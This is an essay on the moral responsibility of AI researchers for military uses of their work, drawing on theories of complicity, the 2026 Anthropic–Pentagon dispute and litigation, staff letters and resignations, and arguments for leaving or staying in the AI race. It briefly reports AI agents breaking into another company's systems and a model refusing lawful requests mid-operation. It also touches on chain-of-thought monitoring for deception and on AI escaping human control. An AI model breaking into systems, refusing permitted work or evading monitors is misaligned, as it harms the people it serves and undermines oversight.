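In "Moral Responsibility of Public Officials" (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, which is the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contribute to an outcome. He preferred to judge each person by whether she helped to cause the outcome and whether she acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance excuses her only if nobody could reasonably expect her to have known better. She can be responsible for a particular harm she didn't foresee if she should have seen that harm of that kind was likely. Thompson preferred this approach to two common alternatives. Blaming the person at the top excuses subordinates who knew what was happening, and blaming the whole organisation puts the same blame on people who did very different things.

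On this view, Greene and the engineers could not shift all the blame onto each other. The engineer who trained the detector helped to cause the strike and knew what the software was for. The data-centre engineer has a good excuse until she learns about Maven. A safety researcher who tests the detector also helps to cause the strike if her results persuade the Pentagon to use it. If she warned that half the detections were wrong and her managers hid this from the Pentagon, she has a much better defence than if she signed the approval herself.

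Thompson still looks for a causal contribution, and in a large project each person's may be too small to matter. The philosopher Christopher Kutz addressed this in *Complicity* (2000), using the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945. About 1,000 aircraft and 8,000 crewmen took part. The firestorm would have happened even if any one of them had been absent, so if blame required making a difference, no crewman could be to blame. Kutz argues that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally do their part in it, whatever difference that part makes.

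The engineer who trains the detector meets this condition. So does an engineer who builds an air gap to win Maven's business, even though the same equipment could serve a hospital. An engineer who keeps a data centre running for thousands of customers intends to take part in a cloud business, but it is much less clear that she takes part in a strike. The safety researcher may object to the strikes and still do her part in fielding the system, because Kutz's condition concerns what she joins in doing, not whether she approves of it.

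The weak point of Kutz's theory is that people can describe a shared activity in more than one way. Almost everyone at a frontier laboratory can always describe their work as just "training a general model". That description is honest while the military is one customer among many and its needs do not affect their work. It becomes an evasion once their team starts choosing training data or changing what the model refuses to do to suit a military customer.

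Chiara Lepora, a doctor who had worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They consider:

- how bad the main wrong is (*B*);
- how responsible the person is for her own act, which depends on whether she acted freely, knew that she was contributing and knew that it was wrong (*R*);
- how much she contributed, including how essential, how close and how reversible her contribution was (*C*);
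- how far she shared the wrongdoer's purpose (*S*).

They combine these as (*R* × *B* × *C*) + (*R* × *S*). In an invented example, a wrongful strike has a badness of 10, the other factors run from 0 to 1, and none of the staff share a wrongful purpose.

| Person | Responsibility | Contribution | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who trains the detector on drone video | 0.9 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Safety researcher who tests it | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
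| Data-centre engineer who has not heard of Maven | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| The same engineer after someone tells her | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |

Nobody can measure these quantities, but some consequences of the formula are clear. Learning about Maven multiplies the data-centre engineer's blame by nine, though her work stays the same. A person who shares a wrongful purpose bears some blame even if she contributes almost nothing. Kraus reports that the Maven team offered a job to an applicant who gave his reason as "I want to reduce the non-American population". If the strike was justified, though, its badness is zero and nobody is complicit in a wrong by helping with it. The theories of complicity therefore can't settle whether a pacifist or a supporter of the war is right about Maven.

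Lepora and Goodin also hold that an act can be complicit and still be the right thing to do. They had in mind aid workers who fed refugees in camps that killers controlled. A safety researcher could use the same defence if her tests spared more people than her help with the project harmed. She would need evidence beyond her good intentions and job title, such as a strike rule that the military changed because of her results.

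### The keener replacement

People who take morally doubtful jobs often say that somebody else would do them anyway. Bernard Williams made this argument as strong as he could in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973). In his example, George, a newly qualified chemist with poor health and small children, can't find work. An older colleague offers him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who has no scruples and will pursue the research with more zeal. George's family needs the money, and the world would be slightly safer with him in the post.

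A utilitarian, who judges acts only by their consequences, would tell George to take the job. Williams thought this was wrong because it treats George as a mere link between other people's plans and their results. He held that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and that George can't set aside a conviction he has built his life around whenever doing so would have better consequences. But Williams did not think such convictions always outweigh the consequences. In a companion example, a captain will execute 20 captives unless a visitor named Jim shoots one of them, and Williams thought Jim should probably shoot.

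Google was in something like George's position, with Palantir as the keener man. Maven's business "brought Palantir back to life", one member of the team told Manson. If the protesters mainly wanted to keep AI out of drone warfare, their victory may have helped a company that was much more committed to that work. If they wanted Google to have no part in it, they succeeded for less than seven years.

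Jonathan Glover tested the excuse in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). He imagines a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. On the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's bowl. On the second, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, but the whole village still goes hungry. Glover concluded that we should count imperceptible harms as fractions of the total. An engineer who improves a detector by a thousandth can't treat her contribution as zero just because nobody would notice it.

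This covers cases where each person's contribution is small, but not cases where someone else would do the same thing. If one bandit stays at home and another takes his place, the villagers lose just as many beans. For such cases Glover looked at side effects, such as the example a refusal sets for others. He was less sympathetic than Williams to people who refuse only to keep their own hands clean, since someone else may suffer as a result.

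### What a departure costs the project

How replaceable a researcher is depends on how long the project takes to replace her, how good the replacement is and how many others leave. A hypothetical project employs 1,000 people for two years. One person leaves at the start, and six months later the project hires someone 90% as productive. The person who left would have supplied 2 person-years of work. Her replacement supplies 1.5 × 0.9, or 1.35, so the project loses 0.65 of its 2,000 person-years.

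Now suppose 200 people leave and the project can find only 50 such replacements. It loses 0.65 for each of the 50 people it replaces and 2 for each of the other 150.

| People who leave | Replacements available | Person-years lost | Share of the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.03% |
| 200 | 200 | 130 | 6.5% |
| 200 | 50 | 332.5 | 17% |

Once replacements run out, each further departure harms the project about three times as much as the first. A researcher who considers only what would happen if she left alone will therefore underestimate her effect if many colleagues are also about to leave.

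The calculation includes how much work a person produces but not how carefully she does it. If the person who leaves was the one who checked the detector's mistakes, a replacement who writes almost as much code but checks half as carefully could make the software more dangerous. This risk is the best reason for a scrupulous person to stay, but it applies only if her job lets her act on her scruples.

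Leaving also changes who remains. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 staff have doubts about the work, all 200 leavers come from this group, and the 50 newcomers have no doubts. The doubters fall from 30% of the staff to 100 out of 850, or 12%, and the next petition will be much easier to ignore. Transfers can have a similar effect. Manson told Hendrix that many technology companies put their government work in separate departments and let objectors work elsewhere. This respects people's consciences but leaves the military work to colleagues who are less likely to question it.

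A resignation can also encourage others. If each one has a 30% chance of prompting one more, a single resignation leads on average to about 1.4 departures, including the first (1 + 0.3 + 0.09 and so on). Others are more likely to follow when the person explains why she is leaving, as the Google staff did in an internal document that collected their reasons. A quiet exit like Rotblat's does not encourage others to leave.

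### What AI professionals think of defence work

A project can replace people who leave only if enough qualified people are willing to do the work. In the autumn of 2019, the political scientist Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but were much less opposed to other military uses of AI, especially logistics software. In 2020, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a survey of 160 AI professionals in the United States. Most felt positive or neutral about working with the Pentagon, and their main reservation was how it might use their work.

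The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. The first was about particular uses of AI, while the second was about working for the Pentagon, and many people who would refuse to build an autonomous weapon don't object to the Pentagon itself. Refusals are therefore likely to have the most effect on the most objectionable projects, where replacements are hard to find. A general-purpose model is much easier to staff, because recruits can think of its military use as someone else's decision.

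Both surveys predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the use of large language models by armed forces, and opinion could since have moved in either direction. Petitions are more recent but, like the 1985 pledge against the Strategic Defense Initiative, are a poorer guide to opinion than surveys. In May 2024 about 200 employees of Google DeepMind, some 5% of its staff, signed a letter against its military contracts, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. The other 95% might have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never seen the letter.

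### Whether only collective refusal matters

A researcher on the invented project usually can't know how many others will leave, so her resignation might be the one that leads managers to cancel it. This gives her a reason to leave even though her absence alone would reduce the project's work by only 0.03%. Suppose that managers will cancel the project once 200 people have resigned, and that she sees a 1 in 500 chance that exactly 199 others will. Her resignation then has a 1 in 500 chance of stopping 2,000 person-years of work. That is an expected reduction of 4 person-years, about six times the 0.65 from her absence alone. If she is sure that almost nobody else will leave, she no longer has this reason.

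Kutz's objection does not depend on those odds. If the project is wrong and an engineer intentionally does her part in it, she is accountable for what it does, even if it would have gone ahead without her. The victims of a wrongful strike could reasonably resent everyone who helped build the targeting system, even if each of them was replaceable.

Williams would add that asking only about the total leaves out whose action it is. George believes that making chemical weapons is wrong, which gives him a reason to refuse that his keener rival lacks. That reason is no stronger if 200 other chemists refuse, and it still holds if they accept. Other concerns can outweigh it, such as keeping his children from going hungry, and it is not a plan to stop the weapons.

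A researcher who refuses alone avoids taking part in a wrong, but to prevent it she usually needs others to refuse with her. "No one individual has the power to stop a large corporation", Laura Nolan said in the 2022 interview, but she could walk away, stop contributing and speak in public.

The Maven petition made joint action easier because it let doubters see that thousands of colleagues agreed with them before they risked their jobs. Such a petition would be harder to organise now. Laura Nolan told Fortune's Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that Google has since closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Laura Nolan also thinks layoffs have weakened the staff's bargaining power. There may be as many doubters among Google's engineers as in 2018, but they have fewer ways to find each other.

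## Researchers and the Pentagon's AI contracts, 2026

In 2018 Google's staff argued over one small Pentagon contract. In January 2026 the Pentagon gave all its AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) by Alex Turner, who was a safety researcher there at the time. Researchers at several frontier laboratories therefore faced the same question at once.

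### Anthropic's two limits

*Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model on the military's classified networks. The company insisted that the military not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which attack targets without a person's decision. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the company's case in San Francisco, wrote in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* (2026) that Anthropic's position was that Claude was "not ready for safe use" in either role.

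Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic until Friday 27 February to drop the limits, and officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act. Anthropic refused. Over the next few days Hegseth and President Trump named it a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. They also told all federal agencies to stop using its products and forbade defence contractors to do any business with it, even non-military business, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Hegseth later backed down on non-military business.

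OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the deadline. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had told employees that he was seeking a contract with the same safeguards as Anthropic's, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*. OpenAI said it had obtained them. But the wording it published allowed use for "all lawful purposes", and it prohibited using the technology to direct autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy required human control. The Pentagon could loosen that limit by changing its own policy.

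### The litigation

The government had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge its use of them in different courts. One is a section of Title 10, the part of the US Code on the armed forces. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, a purchasing law. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review designations under that act.

| | Title 10 | Purchasing law |
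|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | March: blocked the government's measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority |

Lin called the government's record "slim". She found that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example" of Anthropic, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

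The D.C. Circuit majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that persuaded them. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had claimed that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The majority accepted that a model's refusal during an operation could lead to deaths, whatever its maker intended. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought this law also required malice.

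On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. A week later 17 former officials supported the request, among them Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and two former national security advisers, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan. They pointed out that Hegseth had announced the designation four days before he issued the formal determination, which they called "conclusion first and justification later", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also objected that the Pentagon had explained neither why it should be able to carry out mass domestic surveillance nor how lethal autonomous weapons could be reconciled with the American commitment that military AI will comply with international law.

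The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had still not decided. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

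Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. It also raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, the most any company has raised that way, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Anthropic could afford to refuse, though its managers couldn't have known that in February.

### The letters

Before the deadline passed, employees of rival companies OpenAI and Google published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to stand together and refuse the Pentagon's demands. Google staff also wrote privately to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for Gemini, Google's main model, to have the same limits Anthropic had set.

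| Date | Document | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Late February | "We Will Not Be Divided" | Nearly 50 from OpenAI and 175 from Google in an early count |
| Late February | Letter to Jeff Dean | More than 100 at first, later about 250 |
| March | Legal brief supporting Anthropic | 18 from Google DeepMind, as well as staff from OpenAI |
| Late April | Letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive | More than 600 from Google |

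Turner organised the letter to Dean. He had concluded that the resignation of 100 ordinary engineers would matter little to Google, but that losing Dean, who helped lead the Gemini project, would do it serious harm. In 2018 Dean had signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner also feared that a larger group would break up, because Google could offer some members retention bonuses and leave the rest unsure whom to trust.

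Turner drafted a 25-page proposal so that Dean would have something specific to ask for. Under the proposal, a seven-member body would review military contracts, with two seats for Google's cloud business. The reviewers could delay a contract by up to ten days but not block it. If managers overruled them, all the company's AI staff would be informed in a yearly report. Dean did not take up the idea of leading the body. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told Turner to send the proposal to two senior policy staff, who never assessed it.

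Dean signed the brief supporting Anthropic. The New York Times reported that the signatures from Google staff added to some officials' worries about relying on the company, because Google had already dropped Project Maven. The staff therefore had some influence on the Pentagon, even though they could not change Google's position.

On 25 February Turner also sought outside help, asking Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, to support Anthropic publicly. Russell agreed to seek a vote of the members of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose steering committee he chairs. Turner says the association never held the vote or made a statement, and that one reason its interim director gave was that Anthropic had already stood firm. This is only Turner's side of the story, but a professor who has campaigned on an issue,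 and who risks much less than an employee, needs a better reason than that for staying silent.

### Google's contract

Google's agreement, which became public in late April, lets the Pentagon use the company's models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* reports that the agreement restricts domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight. Turner replies that these restrictions do not bind the military, because the contract lists them only as things it "should not" do. If he is right, Google has asked for roughly the limits that Anthropic demanded but has no way to enforce them.

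Google says it reviews public-sector contracts against its policies and AI principles, and that employees can raise concerns without retaliation, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*. Turner acknowledges that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after such a review. But when a contract allows any lawful purpose, reviewers can't assess particular uses because they don't know what those uses will be.

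### Sofia Liguori resigns

Sofia Liguori, an Italian research engineer in London, joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on sending electricity through power grids more efficiently. She learned about Project Nimbus in 2024, when Google fired American employees who had protested it, according to *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* in HR NEWS. Nimbus is a contract worth about $1.2 billion, under which Google and Amazon supply Israel's government with cloud computing and AI.

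She came back from maternity leave in August 2025 and asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that she had felt hypocritical talking about AI for good without mentioning Nimbus. In February 2026 she helped organise a demonstration outside DeepMind's office.

The day after Google announced the Pentagon contract, Liguori began what she called a personal sick-out, using sick leave and holiday to stop working. She formally resigned on 20 October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes her letter to colleagues, in which she wrote that she no longer believed the technology would have "a net positive impact on society". She thought AI might help cut carbon emissions in "a fantasy world", but called racing to deploy AI agents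 in this one "a terrible idea". Other researchers left in 2026 because they feared losing control of AI, whereas she objected to what people were already choosing to do with it.

Liguori worried that she had been "building the nice face of the devil". Nobody has suggested that her grid software helped anyone to kill, and she contributed very little to military work by any of the theories of complicity that apply to Maven. David Mermin had a similar concern about Strategic Defense Initiative grants, because he thought taking part amounted to an endorsement. The argument is persuasive if a company uses its benevolent projects to win trust for the rest of its business. In that case, an engineer on such a project can undo some of the effect by criticising the company in public, which a quiet resignation would not do.

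Some of her factual claims are better supported than others. She calls Google complicit in genocide. Israel rejects the genocide charge, and Google denies that its technology is harming civilians. Journalists have shown that Israel's defence ministry has access to Google tools that can detect faces and track objects. But when Time examined a draft contract in 2024, it found no evidence that the ministry was using Google's cloud to choose targets. The terms of the Pentagon contract, which finally made her stop working, are better established.

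Google might have dismissed Liguori for an open refusal, but the sick-out let her withdraw her labour for almost six months. She said the mental strain had become too great, so she may have needed the leave anyway. It was a weak protest because managers can easily treat one person's absence as a private matter. She later regretted that the staff had not acted together: "We should have gone on strike this year."

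Liguori also risked a lawsuit, because Google staff sign a lifetime promise not to disparage the company. In early November a Google executive told employees in Britain that the company would not enforce the promise against people who criticised it after leaving. Like the change at OpenAI after Kokotajlo refused to sign, this concession helps colleagues who have taken no risk.

### The other departures

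Turner resigned in June without another job lined up. René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android, also left over the contract and said that management had "lost its moral compass". Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, resigned in October. He thought Google's oversight was too weak for classified work and current models "not robust enough", according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, had resigned in March over that company's Pentagon agreement.

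Dean's departure is harder to interpret. He left Google in August after 27 years, as Fortune's *Sudden shakeup at Google DeepMind* (2026) reported. Turner thinks Dean honoured his pledge by leaving, but admits that no public information connects the decision to the contract.

At Google, four people have publicly given military contracts as a reason for leaving, while more than 600 signed the April letter. Others may have left quietly. Many who stayed also disagree with Liguori. She told The Intercept that most colleagues support Anthropic's two limits but disagree much more about military use in general. Many accept that the West has to defend itself against Russia and China.

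### Who should set military policy

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, defended the designation on CNBC in November. He said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and asked who was in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers". He argued that Claude is a risk to contractors if they can't use it for their work. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two that negotiations failed over. Thayer (2026) makes a more careful case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of a technology the military depends on.

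Both arguments rest on a democratic principle. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money for a weapon, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives or Google's engineers. If only a few companies can build the best models, they could decide what an army may do through their terms of use. People who welcome this when they agree with the company might object if it held the opposite views. In 2022, for example, Elon Musk refused Ukraine's request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet.

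This is a strong argument against letting a supplier take part in command. A company that signs a contract and then objects during an operation puts soldiers at risk, and an engineer who secretly weakens a model overrules an elected government by deceit. The argument is much weaker against refusing to sell or to work, because a government's right to decide how it uses force does not entitle it to any particular citizen's labour in peacetime. The Pentagon was free to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from another supplier, which it did.

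The objection is also stronger against powerful people than against ordinary employees. Liguori's resignation did not change military policy. Turner wanted Dean to use his importance to Google to stop a government contract, which comes closer to a veto. Even so, Dean could only have changed what Google sold, and the Pentagon would still have had OpenAI and xAI as suppliers.

Calling an operation "lawful" can also overstate its democratic approval. Congress wrote most surveillance law before AI could combine millions of people's scattered records into profiles, so a lot of surveillance is legal because legislators never considered it. The executive's own lawyers usually decide whether a secret operation is lawful. As Turner told colleagues, the department claimed that its strikes on boats near Venezuela, which had killed more than 150 people by February, were legal. An engineer who doubts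 such judgements can ask Congress to settle the question and can reasonably decline to rely on them until it does.

### Whether refusal weakens the country

Hassabis has defended military work by arguing that Google needs to cooperate with governments so that democratic values prevail. Turner answers that a company can supply AI for the uses it thinks legitimate, such as missile defence, and refuse to supply it for others. How much such limits harm a country depends on what other suppliers can offer.

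Suppose the best model is worth 100 units to the military and the next best 90, and the best model's maker forbids uses worth 5. The military loses 5 units by accepting the limits and 10 by changing supplier, so it should accept them. But it may fear that the model or its maker will refuse to cooperate in the middle of an operation, causing a loss of 200 units. If the chance of that is above 2.5%, the expected loss from a refusal is more than 5 units, and changing supplier becomes the better choice.

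The dispute therefore depends heavily on how likely an interruption is. The two incidents before the D.C. Circuit are weak evidence that Claude would fail in combat, but they were enough for judges who asked only whether the secretary's concern was reasonable. Designating Anthropic also harms national security. The former officials noted that the Pentagon remains interested in Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity abilities.

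The example assumes that a good substitute exists. If every leading laboratory refused and the best remaining model was worth only 40 units, the military would lose 60. A researcher who wants a refusal to succeed has to hope that many others join it, and the more who do, the more seriously she must take the possibility that it will weaken her country. That loss might be worth accepting if the work is wrong, or if rivals agree to similar limits. She can't dismiss it by pointing out that other companies will do the work, because she wants them to refuse too.

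### What a developer can see

The Google staff who wrote to Pichai in April argued that the company could not monitor how the military used its models on classified networks, according to Semafor's *Google staff protest AI-Pentagon deal* (2026). Managers had reassured Turner that the military would get access only through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model. For ordinary customers, Google runs the model on its own computers and can scan the requests for abuse. Turner guesses that for classified work Google instead installs servers inside a military data centre that has no connection to Google's own.

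Defence suppliers rarely see how the military uses what they sell. A missile maker does not review each strike, which is supposed to be the job of government lawyers, inspectors general and congressional committees. What a developer can see also depends partly on its contract. It can ask for its own security-cleared staff to work alongside the customer, and Turner's proposal included audits that respected secrecy. The employees' argument is therefore too strong if it means that no classified work can be acceptable. Turner signed the letter but did not think that refusing all classified contracts was the right policy.

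The argument works better against relying on terms of use. Anthropic faced the same difficulty, since Claude had been running on classified networks under the company's two limits. According to Turner, Anthropic's chief executive still doesn't know what part, if any, Claude played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran. If a developer can't monitor whether a limit is followed, it depends on the customer's honesty. The limit still has some value, because military lawyers can apply it and a whistleblower can report a breach. A "should not" clause is much less useful for both purposes.

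A developer can also train a model to refuse certain requests, a safeguard that works even where the developer can't see how the model is used. But this worried the D.C. Circuit, because a model can refuse a legitimate order as well as a bad one. Someone has to decide in advance which mistakes are worse. For a weapons system, the soldiers and civilians who will bear the consequences have a good claim to share in that decision.

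Turner has another concern, which applies whatever the customer's intentions. DeepMind's safety plans rely partly on trained people reading a model's chain of thought, the running notes in which it works through a problem, for signs of deception. By default, nobody in a military data centre will have that training. The military could train its own monitors, so Google's engineers wouldn't need to read secrets. A safety researcher could reasonably make her help conditional on the military training those monitors.

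### When the employer refuses, or agrees

Anthropic's refusal spared its staff a hard choice about two uses of Claude, but not about the rest. The Pentagon used the company's models to support operations in Iran even after the talks collapsed, and reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader. An Anthropic engineer who thinks either operation was wrong can't justify her work by pointing to the company's refusal, because the refusal concerned other uses.

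The company may also have a different reason for refusing than an engineer who works there. If it objects only that Claude is "not ready" for autonomous weapons, it might allow a more reliable version to be used in them. An engineer who thinks that no machine should decide to kill would then have to object again, this time to her employer. A company can also withdraw a promise, as Google's staff learned in 2025. Employees can therefore rely on their company's refusal, instead of refusing a particular use themselves, only while that refusal lasts and covers what they object to.

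It does not bind employees who disagree with it either. A researcher at Anthropic who believes her country needs autonomous weapons to deter an attack has the same freedom of conscience as Liguori, and may argue for such weapons or move to a company that will build them.

A company that agrees to military work commits its products and money, but it can't accept a share of the blame on an engineer's behalf. She still owes the company honesty, so she should refuse openly, give notice when she leaves, and not sabotage work she has accepted. If she stays on an unrelated project, she is much less responsible for the contract than someone who adapts the model for the military.

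People who made their own public promise have an additional obligation. Hassabis and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg signed the same 2018 pledge as Dean, and both stayed after Google signed the contract. Turner sees three honest options for them: explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, say that they no longer hold it, or resign. They could argue that building a general model is not supporting a weapon, particularly when the contract discourages that use. That argument may be right, but they have to make it publicly, so that the people who relied on the pledge can hear it.

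Employees with less power can try to change the terms of their jobs. A colleague who was leaving for ethical reasons put Liguori in touch with a union drive at DeepMind in London. A union could bargain for a right to transfer out of military work, so that employees who refused it would face only an awkward conversation with a manager. But more willing staff would then do the work, as they do when other technology companies allow transfers. A strike could put more pressure on the company, but only if many of the people who signed letters were also willing to stop work.

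## Leaving or staying in the AI race, 2026

The employees who protested against Google's Pentagon contract feared what a customer might do with AI. Other researchers left their laboratories in 2026 because they thought AI might escape human control and kill everyone. Some colleagues who shared this fear stayed. The usual argument for staying is that if someone is going to build such dangerous AI, careful people should build it first.

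### Coxon and Hubinger

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in almost every field.

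Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* contains a Turkish translation of Coxon's thread about his two employers, OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the danger. In his view, people at Anthropic understood it well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. Coxon called this an arrogant gamble for a private company to take, and argued that anyone who joined in should be extraordinarily confident that no better course was available.

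He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its own rules, and in an interview for Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he said he had not seen it compromise safety to beat its competitors. But he expected it to: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His case for leaving therefore rested on a forecast, which is harder for outsiders to check than Vanunu's photographs. He left after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. He kept his OpenAI equity, but by November he had pledged to donate it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195*.

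Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, the research on making AI pursue the aims its makers intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was "trying its best", but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. He wrote this while working at Anthropic and gave no reason for staying in the passages that newspapers quoted. Stanciuc infers that he accepts the argument that a rival would carry on if Anthropic stopped. He may, but he could also think Anthropic's strategy is mistaken and stay because he believes his research makes its models safer.

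Hubinger's estimate is not unusual among AI researchers. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics. Over half estimated at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

The two men also did different jobs. Coxon helped to make models more capable, so by leaving he stopped adding to the danger he feared. Hubinger worked on safety, and if he left, the race might go on at the same speed with less safety research. But safety staff can also help a company race, because their presence reassures customers and recruits. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned later that autumn. In an essay quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he wrote that AI companies were not nearly careful enough, and that the underlying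 problem was their culture rather than particular rules or laws.

Coxon admitted that his resignation would not slow the race by itself, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. But The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reported a broader response from Congress than earlier warnings by laboratory staff had produced. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. Two days later Trump dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. It's hard to say how much of this Coxon caused, because OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems that July and politicians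 were already alarmed. Hubinger's reply probably helped, because it was difficult to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee when a senior colleague had just agreed with him.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July an open letter from AI laboratory employees, "Pacing the Frontier", warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that countries would need to control the pace of AI development, including ways to check that a rival had slowed down. The letter had 1,224 signatures, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

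He points out that the wording let people sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or whether anyone should slow down yet. The letter therefore showed that concern was widespread but gave little indication of what its signatories would do about it. They did not promise to stop working if the government ignored them. The companies could also endorse the letter easily, because it required nothing of them.

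Still, the signatories correctly identified why one company rarely stops alone. They wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and they wanted the government to change that. An employee who thinks her laboratory is trapped in a race can at least urge the government to act while she stays, which is a far smaller sacrifice than resigning. The dialogue that the US and China agreed to in September was a small step in the same direction.

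### The argument for staying

The blogger Scott Alexander defended staying in a late 2026 essay against what he called SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Supporters of SURA say that employees who fear superintelligence should quit whatever their role, even if their company is better than its competitors. Alexander would prefer a pause that all governments agree on, and failing that a pause among the most careful companies, as he explained in a reply quoted by Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. But he wants those companies to be well placed if no general pause happens. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summarises this fallback plan:

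1. The careful companies widen their lead as much as they can.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously powerful, they pause together.
3. They use the pause to make one system as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before a less careful company catches up.

An individual researcher's argument for staying has four premises: other developers will build superintelligence even if her laboratory stops; the outcome will be safer if a careful laboratory gets there first; if hers stops alone, the lead will pass to a worse company or to China; and by staying, she helps her laboratory to lead or to be careful. Like Rotblat's justification, this one is conditional, so it fails if any premise turns out to be false. In "Why would anyone build it?" (November 2026), the law professor Roberto Tallarita finds the same reasons among the atomic bomb's builders. Their main premise had stopped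 being true before most of them arrived at Los Alamos.

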